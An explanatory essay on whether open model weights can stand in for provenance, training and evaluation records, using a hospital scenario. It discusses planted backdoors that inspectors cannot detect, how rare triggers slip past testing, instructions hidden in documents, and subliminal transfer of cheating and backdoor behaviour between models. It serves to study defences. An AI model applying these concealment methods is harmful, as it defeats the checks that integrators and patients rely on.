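# Does publishing model weights substitute for documentation in downstream safety assessment?

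## What is released with a model, and what an integrator must find out

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output for a given input, so that anyone can download and run it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), so most organisations that want one build on somebody else's. An organisation that does this is an integrator, and anyone who trained or modified the model before the integrator received it is an upstream developer.

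Upstream developers who publish a model's weights often withhold the training data, the training code and the full test results. The integrator still has to decide whether the model is safe enough for the job. Unlike a customer of a closed model, the integrator has the whole model on its own machines, but it has only a partial account of how the model was made. The dispute is over how far having the model can make up for the gaps in that account.

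### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

The definition in NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, a background chapter in a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, is a plain one. Weights are the numerical parameters inside a model that determine its output, and training sets their values by means of numerous examples. For a language model the arithmetic is easy to state. The model takes in the text so far as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next:

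p(next token | text so far; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights. Training starts with values of θ that produce gibberish and adjusts them in small steps, over what may be trillions of tokens of text, to reduce the sum of −log p(actual next token). The sum is computed from the training text, but the weights file contains only θ. After training, the developer could delete the text and the model would run exactly as before.

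A model's architecture is the arrangement of operations that use the weights, including how many layers there are and what multiplies what. Without it, the weights are just a long list of numbers, so publishers also supply code for running the model. Training a model requires different code, and Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama models come with only the code for running them.

Few models reach an integrator straight from their first training. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on additional data, adjusting its weights to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the student's file need not contain any of the teacher's weights. NTIA lists further ways of altering a model that need no new data, such as storing the weights at lower precision, removing some of them, or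 merging several models into one. A model's lineage is the chain of base models, teachers and modifications behind it.

### Three kinds of record

A provenance record states who produced a file, from what, and by what steps. A training record describes the training data and procedures, including where the data came from and how the developer filtered it. An evaluation record lists the tests run on the model, with their methods and results.

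Publishers tend to put parts of all three into one document, the model card, which describes a model's uses, training, tests and limits. Some developers add a datasheet for the training data. A developer can write these documents whether or not it publishes any weights, and NTIA recommends that makers of closed models provide comprehensive documentation to become more transparent. A downloadable model can therefore have far less documentation than a closed one.

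### From weights alone to fully open

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access. The lowest is a model that no outsider can use. The higher levels are, in ascending order, hosted applications and APIs (interfaces through which other software sends requests to the model), downloadable weights, weights with data and code under a restrictive licence, and all of these without restrictions on use. A fully open model, in the sense that matters for safety assessment, comes with its weights, training data, training code and evaluation records.

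Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is close to the weights-only level. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company put the weights on Hugging Face in November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. Moonshot's launch post on the Kimi site does identify the parent model, describing K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training (training after the first long pass over general text). According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, K3 itself was released with a technical report and some of the company's software for running models and agents.

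NVIDIA (2026), the chip maker, offers K3 on its own service and publishes a model card that lists the size of the text and image training data, and the methods of collecting and labelling them, as "Undisclosed". NVIDIA adds that Moonshot's own card also leaves out the pretraining datasets. The same gap applies to K3.1 Pro, which started from K3's weights. NVIDIA's card is more detailed on evaluation. It gives results on ten benchmarks, including 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, along with the settings for reasoning effort and randomness. But the figures come from Moonshot, and none of the ten benchmarks is a safety test.

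Olmicro, a suite of five small base models that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released on 30 November 2026, is at the fuller end of the range. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists the weights, the training data and code, the evaluation results, and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at successive points in training. Someone who doubts Ai2's account can repeat the training, which takes about a day on one eight-GPU machine for the smallest model and about a week on sixteen such machines for the largest.

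Some fully open models are larger than Olmicro. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* presents Apertus, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with its data, code and methods all public, and the European Open Source AI Index links to the datasets behind each stage of Ai2's 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has forty times as many parameters as the larger Apertus and about a thousand times as many as the largest Olmicro, so an integrator cannot get both the largest model and the fullest records in one release.

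Most releases fall somewhere in between, and the label "open" is a poor indication of where. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, examined more than 45 systems on 14 dimensions, from training data to licensing, and found that many self-described open-source models were "open weight" at best. They argue that openness has several components and comes in degrees, an idea that later transparency scores build on. They also suspect that some companies withhold data to escape scrutiny, and that an exemption for open models in European law gives them a further incentive. Companies can also have more legitimate reasons to withhold data, such as protecting intellectual property and the privacy of people who appear in the data.

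### A hospital and its eight questions

Suppose a hospital group wants software to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what treatment should follow. It chooses an open-weight model because it can run one on its own servers, so that no patient's notes leave the building. A small company made the model by fine-tuning a large laboratory's published base model on medical text, and the hospital group downloads it from a hosting platform. Arrangements like this are ordinary. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models pass through many stages of modification and redistribution more often than closed ones do, frequently across jurisdictions. Any single actor involved then has a chance to introduce harmful behaviour, and it is harder to establish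 afterwards who was responsible.

A draft that leaves out an allergy or doubles a dose could kill a patient. The hospital needs answers to eight questions before it uses the model on a ward.

1. Are these the files the publisher released? Weights circulate through platforms, private exchange and peer-to-peer torrents, and a torrent leaves the recipient dependent on whoever is sharing it. The hospital would like an attestation: a signed statement, checkable by others, that a file was built from a given source by a given process.

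2. Which models does it descend from? The small company names the laboratory's base model. The base model may have had a teacher that nobody mentions. Flaws can come down the line from any ancestor, and so can licence conditions.

3. What data trained it? The hospital would want to know whether the company used real patients' notes, and with whose permission, and whether the clinical guidance in the data is current. Researchers have a technique called membership inference, a test that tries to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data.

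4. Are its benchmark scores contaminated? Contamination is the presence of test questions in the training data. If the company advertises a high mark on a medical examination and the model met the examination paper in training, the mark is worth little.

5. How does it behave in our use, including under misuse? This covers the omitted allergy and the doubled dose. It also covers a member of staff who tries to get something improper out of the system, or a referral letter with instructions to the model buried in its text.

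6. Does it hide conditional behaviour? A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that appears only under a particular condition, say a certain phrase in the notes or a date after which the drafts change.

7. What did earlier safety tests find? The laboratory may have tested its base model for months. Those results concern the model as it was before the small company altered it, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can wear away a model's safeguards without anyone intending it.

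8. How shall we learn of defects found later? When outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version for everyone. It has no such lever for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count. The makers of ordinary software have a partial remedy in the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product, which lets a user look up whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models, datasets and their documentation.

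The questions require different kinds of evidence. The fifth concerns behavior that the hospital can elicit and observe on its own machines. The question about earlier safety tests concerns events in someone else's laboratory, and the one about defects discovered later concerns events that haven't happened yet. The questions about ancestry, data, contamination and backdoors concern events during training that may have left traces in the weights.

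### Two senses of "substitute"

The claim that open weights can stand in for documentation could mean that the contents of the record can be recovered from the weights. The hospital would examine the weights and work out for itself which base model the model descends from, or whether a certain collection of medical notes was in the training data. The measure of success is how often the reconstruction matches what a truthful record would have contained.

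The claim that weights can substitute for documentation could also mean that the integrator's own tests make the documentation unnecessary, without anyone having to reconstruct it. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge summaries could run it on two thousand old cases, have doctors check the drafts, and find out what it needs to know without learning what the training data were. Documentation is unnecessary in this sense when, given the test results, nothing it could plausibly contain would change the decision. This can be true for one use and false for another. A day's testing might be enough for a tool that suggests titles for internal memos. For discharge summaries, a truthful note that the fine-tuning data included dosing tables with errors would surely change what the hospital did next, even if all two thousand drafts had looked fine.

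Either claim can be true without the other. A hospital might identify the base model with near certainty and still not know how the laboratory tested it. Or it might recover nothing about the training data but have tests so close to its real work that it doesn't need to. Both claims are also easier to support when the records are poor, because a model card full of errors is little use anyway. The answer therefore depends heavily on how good the records are.

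A record can also help testers decide what to test. Hugging Face, the company behind the hosting platform, said in its 2024 response to NTIA's request for comments that knowing how a developer trained a model, where its data may pose risks and how it was tested helps others find its weak points. Someone who knew about the tables could probably choose two hundred cases that would reveal the dosing errors, while two thousand random cases might miss them.

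### What each side holds

One argument for testing a model is that its model card may be unreliable. Hugging Face argues that a developer's own evaluations may understate a model's limits, often without any intent to mislead, because commercial priorities differ from the public's. It cites flattering choices of metric, careless removal of test questions from training data, and results reported for a version other than the one in the product. An outsider who has the weights can run the actual model under controlled conditions and do tests for memorised text or contamination that need more access than an API reliably gives. Tse and colleagues, writing for the social enterprise Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, add that researchers can compare a developer's claims with what the model does, and that testers can attack it with the same tools as a real adversary. In principle, the hospital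 can do all this too. Bengio and colleagues agree that having more examiners makes it more likely that someone will find a harmful flaw, but they caution that this is not guaranteed.

Others hold that weights provide "only the finished artifact", as *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) puts it. The paper contrasts weights with ordinary open-source software, where access to the code lets a reader see how a program works and check its makers' claims. It argues that without the training data and post-training methods, outsiders can observe a model's outputs but cannot verify safety claims or fully explain the behaviour they see. Much of what affects safety is also decided before release, through the choice of data. Ai2, which is known for fully open models, likewise wrote of an earlier release that "Open weights alone aren't enough".

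Casper and colleagues give an example of this objection in practice. Several research groups removed dangerous biological material from training data and found that this greatly reduced the resulting models' knowledge of it. Another group tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Anyone can download gpt-oss and test its knowledge of biology, but that doesn't explain why the results differed. Model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered out and how much compute it used to do so, which makes a precise comparison hard. Casper and colleagues value open weights for the independent research they allow, but they also ask for openness about methods and evaluations.

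Hugging Face, too, is only partly on the testing side. In the same response, it asks for evaluations to be accompanied by documentation of the development process and test methods, and it reports that its decisions about whether to keep a model on the platform have depended on both. The two camps differ more in what they compare than in what they recommend. Hugging Face was comparing open weights with closed models behind an API, and NTIA was also considering what public weights add to the risks and benefits of closed ones. Tan and colleagues compared weights with software whose full source is public. One can consistently think that weights alone are much better than an API and much worse than weights with records. The hospital has already downloaded its model, so the comparison with an API no longer helps it. It needs to know what the missing records would have added, which depends first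 on how much of their content is still present in the weights.

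## What theory says can be learned from weights

Training calculates weights from data. Different data can lead to the same weights, so running the calculation backwards from a weights file would not always recover a single training record.

### Different data, same weights

A model learns from its data a small batch at a time. For each example in the batch, the training code computes a gradient, which describes how the model's error on that example would change if each weight changed slightly. The code averages the gradients and moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the error:

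new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the batch)

η sets the length of the step. The examples affect the weights only through their average gradient, so two batches with the same average gradient change the weights by the same amount. For example, suppose a model with a single weight w predicts y as wx, and its error is half the squared difference. The gradient for one example (x, y) is then (wx − y)x, which is −xy at w = 0. A batch with the examples (1, 6) and (2, 3) has an average gradient of −6, and so does a batch with (1, 2) and (2, 5). Both batches produce the same new value of w, so no one can tell from that value alone which batch was used.

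A real model has millions or billions of weights, and all of them have to match at once. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) nevertheless showed, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, that near matches are easy to find. When someone exercises the legal right to have their data erased, some companies might respond by adjusting a model's weights until they resemble those of a model that never saw the data. Thudi and colleagues objected that this resemblance proves nothing, because training without the data might also have produced the original weights.

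They call the substitution of other data "forging". To forge a step that had used a particular example, they drew many random batches from the rest of the dataset, computed the update each would have caused, and kept the batch whose update was closest to the original. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, batches of 1,000 images brought the weights to within about 0.000001 of the result of the original step. When they drew from only 1,000 images in all, a sixtieth of the dataset, the gap was still below 0.0001.

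Large batches drawn from the same source produce nearly the same update, whichever examples they contain. If σ² is the variance of the update from one example, the average over b examples has variance σ²/b, and the chance that this average lies more than ε from the mean is at most σ²/(bε²), which shrinks as b grows. Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove from the weights that a given example was absent from training. Even the full sequence of intermediate weights would not prove this, and an auditor can usefully check only the training process itself.

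The proof assumes that both batches come from the same source. A company that trained on one patient's notes could have reached nearly the same weights with another patient's notes, so no one can prove from the weights that the first patient's notes were left out. The proof doesn't show that the company could have reached those weights by training on tax law. It rules out certainty about individual items, but the weights could still support conclusions about the kind of data used. They could also provide weaker evidence about individual texts, which membership inference tries to extract.

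Later work also suggests that forging is harder than it first appeared. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether a forged step could pass for an honest one. Even honest recomputation is slightly inexact, because graphics chips may add numbers in a different order each time, but the resulting errors were tiny for most of their models. Forgeries that replaced a whole batch produced errors at least ten thousand times as large at the two higher numerical precisions tested, and about a hundred times as large at the lowest. Errors from forgeries that replaced a single example varied widely, and at the lowest precision some were as small as the honest errors. The largest model tested had under six million parameters.

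*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) approaches the same question through geometry. It proves that, under mild conditions, the volume of the set of data points whose gradient comes within ε of a target shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, making ε ten times smaller shrinks the bound by a factor of 10^50. Forged data exist, but a random draw will almost never produce them, and they may look odd enough for an auditor to notice.

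Both findings help auditors who have a training log, because they make such records easier to trust. Suliman and colleagues' verifier recomputes each step from the saved weights and the batch supposedly used next, and Dixit and colleagues' auditor checks the batches for anything unusual. An auditor could attempt these checks on a fully open release such as Olmicro. The hospital has only the final weights, so it has no steps to recompute, and the work on forging doesn't make the missing records any easier to reconstruct.

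### What a clean test run establishes

Suppose the hospital gives up on reconstructing the record and relies on testing. Let p be the probability that a draft contains a dangerous error. If the tests are independent, the probability that n drafts in a row are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

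Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended that surgeons use it when n is above 30, so that they don't take a complication rate of zero at face value.

After 3,000 clean drafts, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. That still allows 1,000 dangerous drafts in a million. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests can't distinguish these cases. To lower the bound to one in a million, the hospital would need three million clean drafts, which would take doctors 250,000 hours to read at five minutes each.

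Even this requires the test cases to resemble next year's patients and the doctors to recognise every dangerous error they read. Near-identical cases from one ward also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

The bound is also no protection against a failure that depends on a rare condition. Suppose a backdoor responds to a condition that one prompt in ten million meets. The probability that at least one of 3,000 random prompts meets it is

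1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^3000 ≈ 0.0003

The hospital would therefore miss the condition 9,997 times out of 10,000. It would need about 30 million random prompts for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. An attacker who knows the condition can put the right phrase in a referral letter.

Records can reduce the amount of testing needed. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, accept the rule as very accurate for large n but focus on what prior information can add. An evaluation record is prior information. If the company that fine-tuned the model could show 27,000 clean drafts by the same model for similar patients, the hospital could pool them with its own 3,000 and lower the bound from 0.1% to 0.01%. Clean drafts by the base model would not count in the same way, since fine-tuning may have changed the failure rate.

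A training record can save even more testing, as the faulty dosing tables show. Suppose one of them causes half of all drafts for patients on a certain drug to fail, and one patient in 5,000 takes that drug. The overall failure rate is then one in 10,000, so testing 3,000 random cases has about a 26% chance of revealing the fault. Someone who has read about the table in the training record can test ten patients on that drug and have a 99.9% chance of revealing it.

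### Backdoors that an inspector cannot detect

The analysis so far considers only the model's inputs and outputs. The hospital also has the weights, but cryptographers have proved that for some models, inspecting the weights won't reveal a hidden condition.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications and finds nothing wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues found that whether a more thorough inspector could do better depends on what the inspector has access to.

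Goldwasser and colleagues' broader theorem concerns an inspector who can submit inputs and see outputs but can't see the weights. Anyone can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient inspector will find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. An inspector is efficient if the computing time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Having the weights helps here, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the added machinery from someone who reads the file. But a reader who found the machinery still could not efficiently produce an input that triggers it.

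Their other theorem is much narrower, but it applies to an inspector who has everything, including the weights, the architecture and the training data. It covers two kinds of simple network, each with one hidden layer of randomly chosen features, and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient inspector can then distinguish the backdoored network from one trained without tampering, provided that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Developers usually train a network's initial random weights further, and it remained an open question whether such a backdoor would survive that.

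*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences between inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. For these networks, the honest and backdoored weights have almost the same probability distribution, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether a network has a backdoor. The backdoor lets its owner find, for any input, a very different input that the model treats as nearly the same. Such pairs exist in honest networks too, so finding one by brute force would not prove tampering.

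Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions, because their developers train the first layer along with the rest. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an earlier construction that applies to some language models, but they judge it far from practical. They also note a benign use of their own method, which is that a trainer who has planted such a secret can later prove authorship of the model. Weights can therefore carry one piece of provenance if the trainer plants it in advance.

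### The 2026 reply

Most attackers create a backdoor by adding training examples that pair some condition with the behaviour they want, rather than by designing the weights by hand. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that backdoors made this way can't have cryptographic protection.

In the attacks that Kaneko considers, the rule that decides which inputs set off the backdoor (the trigger rule) enters training only through the labels, by determining which examples are paired with the planted response. If training on m labelled examples produces a model that gives this response to the right inputs, including new ones, then the training procedure has learned the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with m labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger rule that is too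 hard for this defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of sixteen numbers as inputs. One trigger rule depended on whether the number in a single secret position was large. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models applied the rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions scored 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all sixteen numbers using secret multipliers, which resembles a cryptographic problem. Both sides stayed at about 50%, which is chance, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

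The result is less reassuring for the hospital than it first appears. It concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender starts with labelled examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, and Kaneko states that having the weights doesn't by itself supply them. In one experiment, searching the suspect model produced usable examples when the trigger consisted of up to eight strings that all had to appear, but most runs failed at ten. The search also used the exact sentence that the backdoor produced, which a hospital with only a vague suspicion would not know.

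Kaneko also assumes that the training procedure is public, apart from the trigger rule, and in the experiments the defender fine-tunes the same base model as the attacker. The central step of the proof uses labelled examples and knowledge of how the model was trained, but not the suspect weights. Many open-weight publishers withhold documentation of that training.

The positive and negative theorems concern different attackers, so they don't contradict each other. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) explains that the impossibility results assume an attacker who constructs the weights, whereas Kaneko's result applies to one who has to install the behaviour by training on poisoned data. Kaneko's own list of exceptions also includes tampering with the randomness of training and using inputs specially optimised for the trigger. The hospital can't tell from the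 theorems which kind of attacker it might face. It would need a trustworthy provenance record to know whether the small company only fine-tuned the model or also edited the file directly.

Several of these researchers look for a remedy in the training process. In his talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Jacob Hilton describes a related game in which an attacker with a secret key defeats any defender with limited computing power. He says a defender who could see how the model was constructed might avoid the problem, and he suggests monitoring the training data and the model during training. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a trainer followed an agreed procedure. The proofs would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and they suit a customer who specifies the training in advance better than one who downloads a finished model. A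 user can also add random noise to inputs, which can disable a backdoor without anyone having to find it, but only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input.

### Possible and probable

None of these theorems gives the probability that a model on a hosting platform has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues write that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of one. That is reasonable given what a skilled attacker could do, but a hospital choosing between three models needs to know how common attackers are and how skilled they tend to be. It may be that nobody capable of hiding a backdoor perfectly has tampered with any of the three, and that a careless attacker has left one that can be detected.

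Many of the hospital's worries don't involve an attacker. Nobody designed the faulty dosing table to escape inspection, and a company that forgets to name its base model may not have disguised the weights. Proofs about the best possible concealment have little bearing on such accidents. Experiments on real models are needed to determine whether ordinary training leaves enough evidence to identify a model's data or ancestors, and whether backdoor scanners catch the attacks people actually use.

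## Experiments that recover training data and ancestry from weights

When a model's documentation is missing, its ancestry is what researchers can recover most reliably. Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than its original training did, so a fine-tuned model stays similar enough to its parent that the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence. Training data is harder to recover. Researchers have extracted whole books from some models, but for most individual texts, they can tell whether a model was trained on them only slightly better than by guessing.

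### Testing whether two models are related

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares two weight files. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of weights are independent, meaning that each model began training from its own random starting values. If the evidence against this hypothesis is strong enough, the tester rejects it and concludes that one model descends from the other or that they have a common ancestor.

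The test relies on a symmetry in how language models are built. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, each of which computes one number from the layer's input. Shuffling the units in a layer, along with the weights that lead into and out of each one, leaves the model's output exactly the same. The order of the units comes from the random starting values, and ordinary training methods treat all units alike, so every order is equally likely when a model is trained from scratch. Fine-tuning preserves that order. The 57th unit in a base model therefore still resembles the 57th unit in its descendants, but is no more likely to resemble the 57th unit in an unrelated model than any other unit in that layer.

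In the simplest version of the test, the tester shuffles one model's units 99 times and measures the distance between the two weight files each time. If the models are independent, the original order is just one more random order, with a 1 in 100 chance of giving the smallest distance of the hundred. When it does give the smallest, the p-value is 0.01. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.)

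Smaller p-values would require more shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues replace the shuffling with a calculation. For each layer, the tester does the following:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the weights leading into every unit of the first model and those leading into every unit of the second.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Compare the pairing with the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

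r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, and d is the difference between a unit's position in the first model and its partner's position in the second. If every unit has the same position as its partner, r is 1. For independent models every pairing is equally likely, so r is usually close to 0 and the p-value follows from a standard formula. With ten units, a random pairing would match all ten positions about once in 3.6 million tries. Real layers have thousands of units, and the tester combines the p-values from all the layers.

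Zhu and colleagues ran this test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same seven-billion-parameter Llama architecture. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs, and in the comparisons with Meta's Llama 2 they were too small for the computer to represent. One of Llama 2's descendants, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

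Access to the weights mattered here because the models' predictions alone were a misleading guide to ancestry. By a standard measure of how far two models' predictions diverge, Llama 2 was closer to Amber, an unrelated model, than to its own descendant, Code Llama.

Someone can disguise a model's origin from the test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that pairs the units twice, using two different sets of internal signals, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling affects both pairings in the same way, so they still match. This version's output is not guaranteed to be a valid p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 unrelated pairs of models. It also recognised a related pair after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It works across architectures too, and it identified which layers Meta kept when it cut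 Llama 3.1 8B down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

### Candidates and controls

Outputs can also reveal ancestry if the tester has a good baseline. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave a suspected parent and child the same random prompts and counted how often both produced the same next token. They also measured how often the child agreed with control models, which are known not to be its parent. Their test reports a parent only if that model agrees with the child significantly more often than every other model in the comparison does.

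They evaluated it on two Hugging Face collections with more than 600 models in all. One had 10 base models and 100 derived ones, and the other had 57 base models and 383 derived ones. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parents it reported were correct (precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the real relationships (recall).

Precision depends heavily on the controls. With only four chosen at random, it fell to 55% on the first collection and below 10% on the second, which included many specialised models. Nikolić and colleagues warn that two independently developed medical models may give very similar answers because they serve the same field, so the hospital would need other medical models among its controls. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody has altered the model to fool the tester.

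Both methods need candidates to test. The small company has named a laboratory's base model, so the hospital can download that model and check the claim, with a very low risk of error if the company hasn't disguised anything. If the claim is false, the hospital has to guess at other ancestors and test each one. Zhu and colleagues' test can't be used on an ancestor whose weights nobody has published, and it can't distinguish a parent from a sibling.

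A larger gap is that Zhu and colleagues' definition counts a distilled model as independent of its teacher if it starts from its own random weights. When they trained two models on the same data from different starting weights, the test correctly found no relation. The test traces inherited weights, but a model can inherit a good deal in other ways, such as through distillation.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

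A hospital that knows its model's base model can look up the base model's known flaws. Tse and colleagues point out that a few open base models underlie a large share of applications, so one unresolved flaw can cause failures in many products at once. The case for also knowing the teacher model rests on subliminal learning, in which a student model takes on a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this finding in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026.

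van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the central experiment. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal or person and then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. From 30,000 answers they removed anything badly formatted and kept 10,000. They fine-tuned a student on these, starting from the same base model as the teacher but without the instruction. A control student learned from numbers that the base model had produced with no such instruction.

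One of the largest effects was in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, where the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians and the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump did so in about 78%. But Qwen students became less likely to name the elephant, the dog and the tiger after learning from teachers with a preference for those animals, and Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

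Reading the training data would not have helped much. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a primed teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than guessing. A more sophisticated detector might succeed, but even if a company published the whole dataset, an integrator would probably learn less from it than from one sentence naming the model that wrote it.

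More serious traits than a fondness for an animal can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that cheated at computer chess, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained only on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students' training data contained no names or French, but they answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none of those with men's names.

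In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which carry more information than the numbers alone. The French backdoor also transferred through the numbers alone, but it was weaker and required fifty times as much data. Dubiński and colleagues present their work as proof that such transfer is possible and do not say how often it happens in commercial training.

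The teacher and student shared a base model in all these successes, and Cloud and colleagues had reported that the effect disappears when their base models differ. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with a teacher trained to count letters. A student with the teacher's base improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy at letter counting by learning from the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly.

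A shared base makes the transfer of a trait from teacher to student far more likely and usually far stronger, but an integrator can't rule it out for other pairs. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials on small models that differed in known ways. When teacher and student shared a base, 97% of students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median rise in that animal's probability among these students was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting values and the order of their training data, 19% of students did so, with a median rise of 0.8 points. A few rises were much larger, up to 61 points.

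Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights, but Tang and colleagues found it under full fine-tuning in one small model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt used in training and in 12.9% under an empty prompt, close to the original 8.9%. A hospital could therefore test a model under one prompt and find nothing, then see the trait appear after somebody rewrites the prompt.

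Zhu and colleagues' test helps little when the teacher and the student both descend from the laboratory's base model, which is the case where the transfer is strongest. The test will show that they are related whether or not one taught the other. The hospital already knew about the common base, and it would need a provenance record to learn that there was a teacher.

### Was this text in the training data?

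Models tend to predict a text better if they have trained on it, and membership inference uses this tendency to judge whether a text was in the training data. The usual score is the text's average loss per token, −log p, the same quantity that training reduces. A low loss suggests that the model trained on the text, but the text may just be easy to predict. For example, a standard consent form will have a low loss in many models that never trained on that copy.

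A stronger attack corrects for this. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. The attacker trains a number of reference models, some with the text in question and some without it, and records the loss that each model gives the text. The attacker then compares how well the two groups explain the loss in the suspect model:

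score = p(observed loss | text included) / p(observed loss | text left out)

A score of 1 means that the loss is no evidence either way.

Researchers commonly summarise an attack's success by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training set gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Carlini and colleagues argue that what matters is whether the attack can identify any training texts with confidence, which an average like AUC can hide. They prefer to measure how many training texts an attack finds while wrongly flagging at most one in a thousand of the other texts, and they found that most earlier attacks did poorly by that measure.

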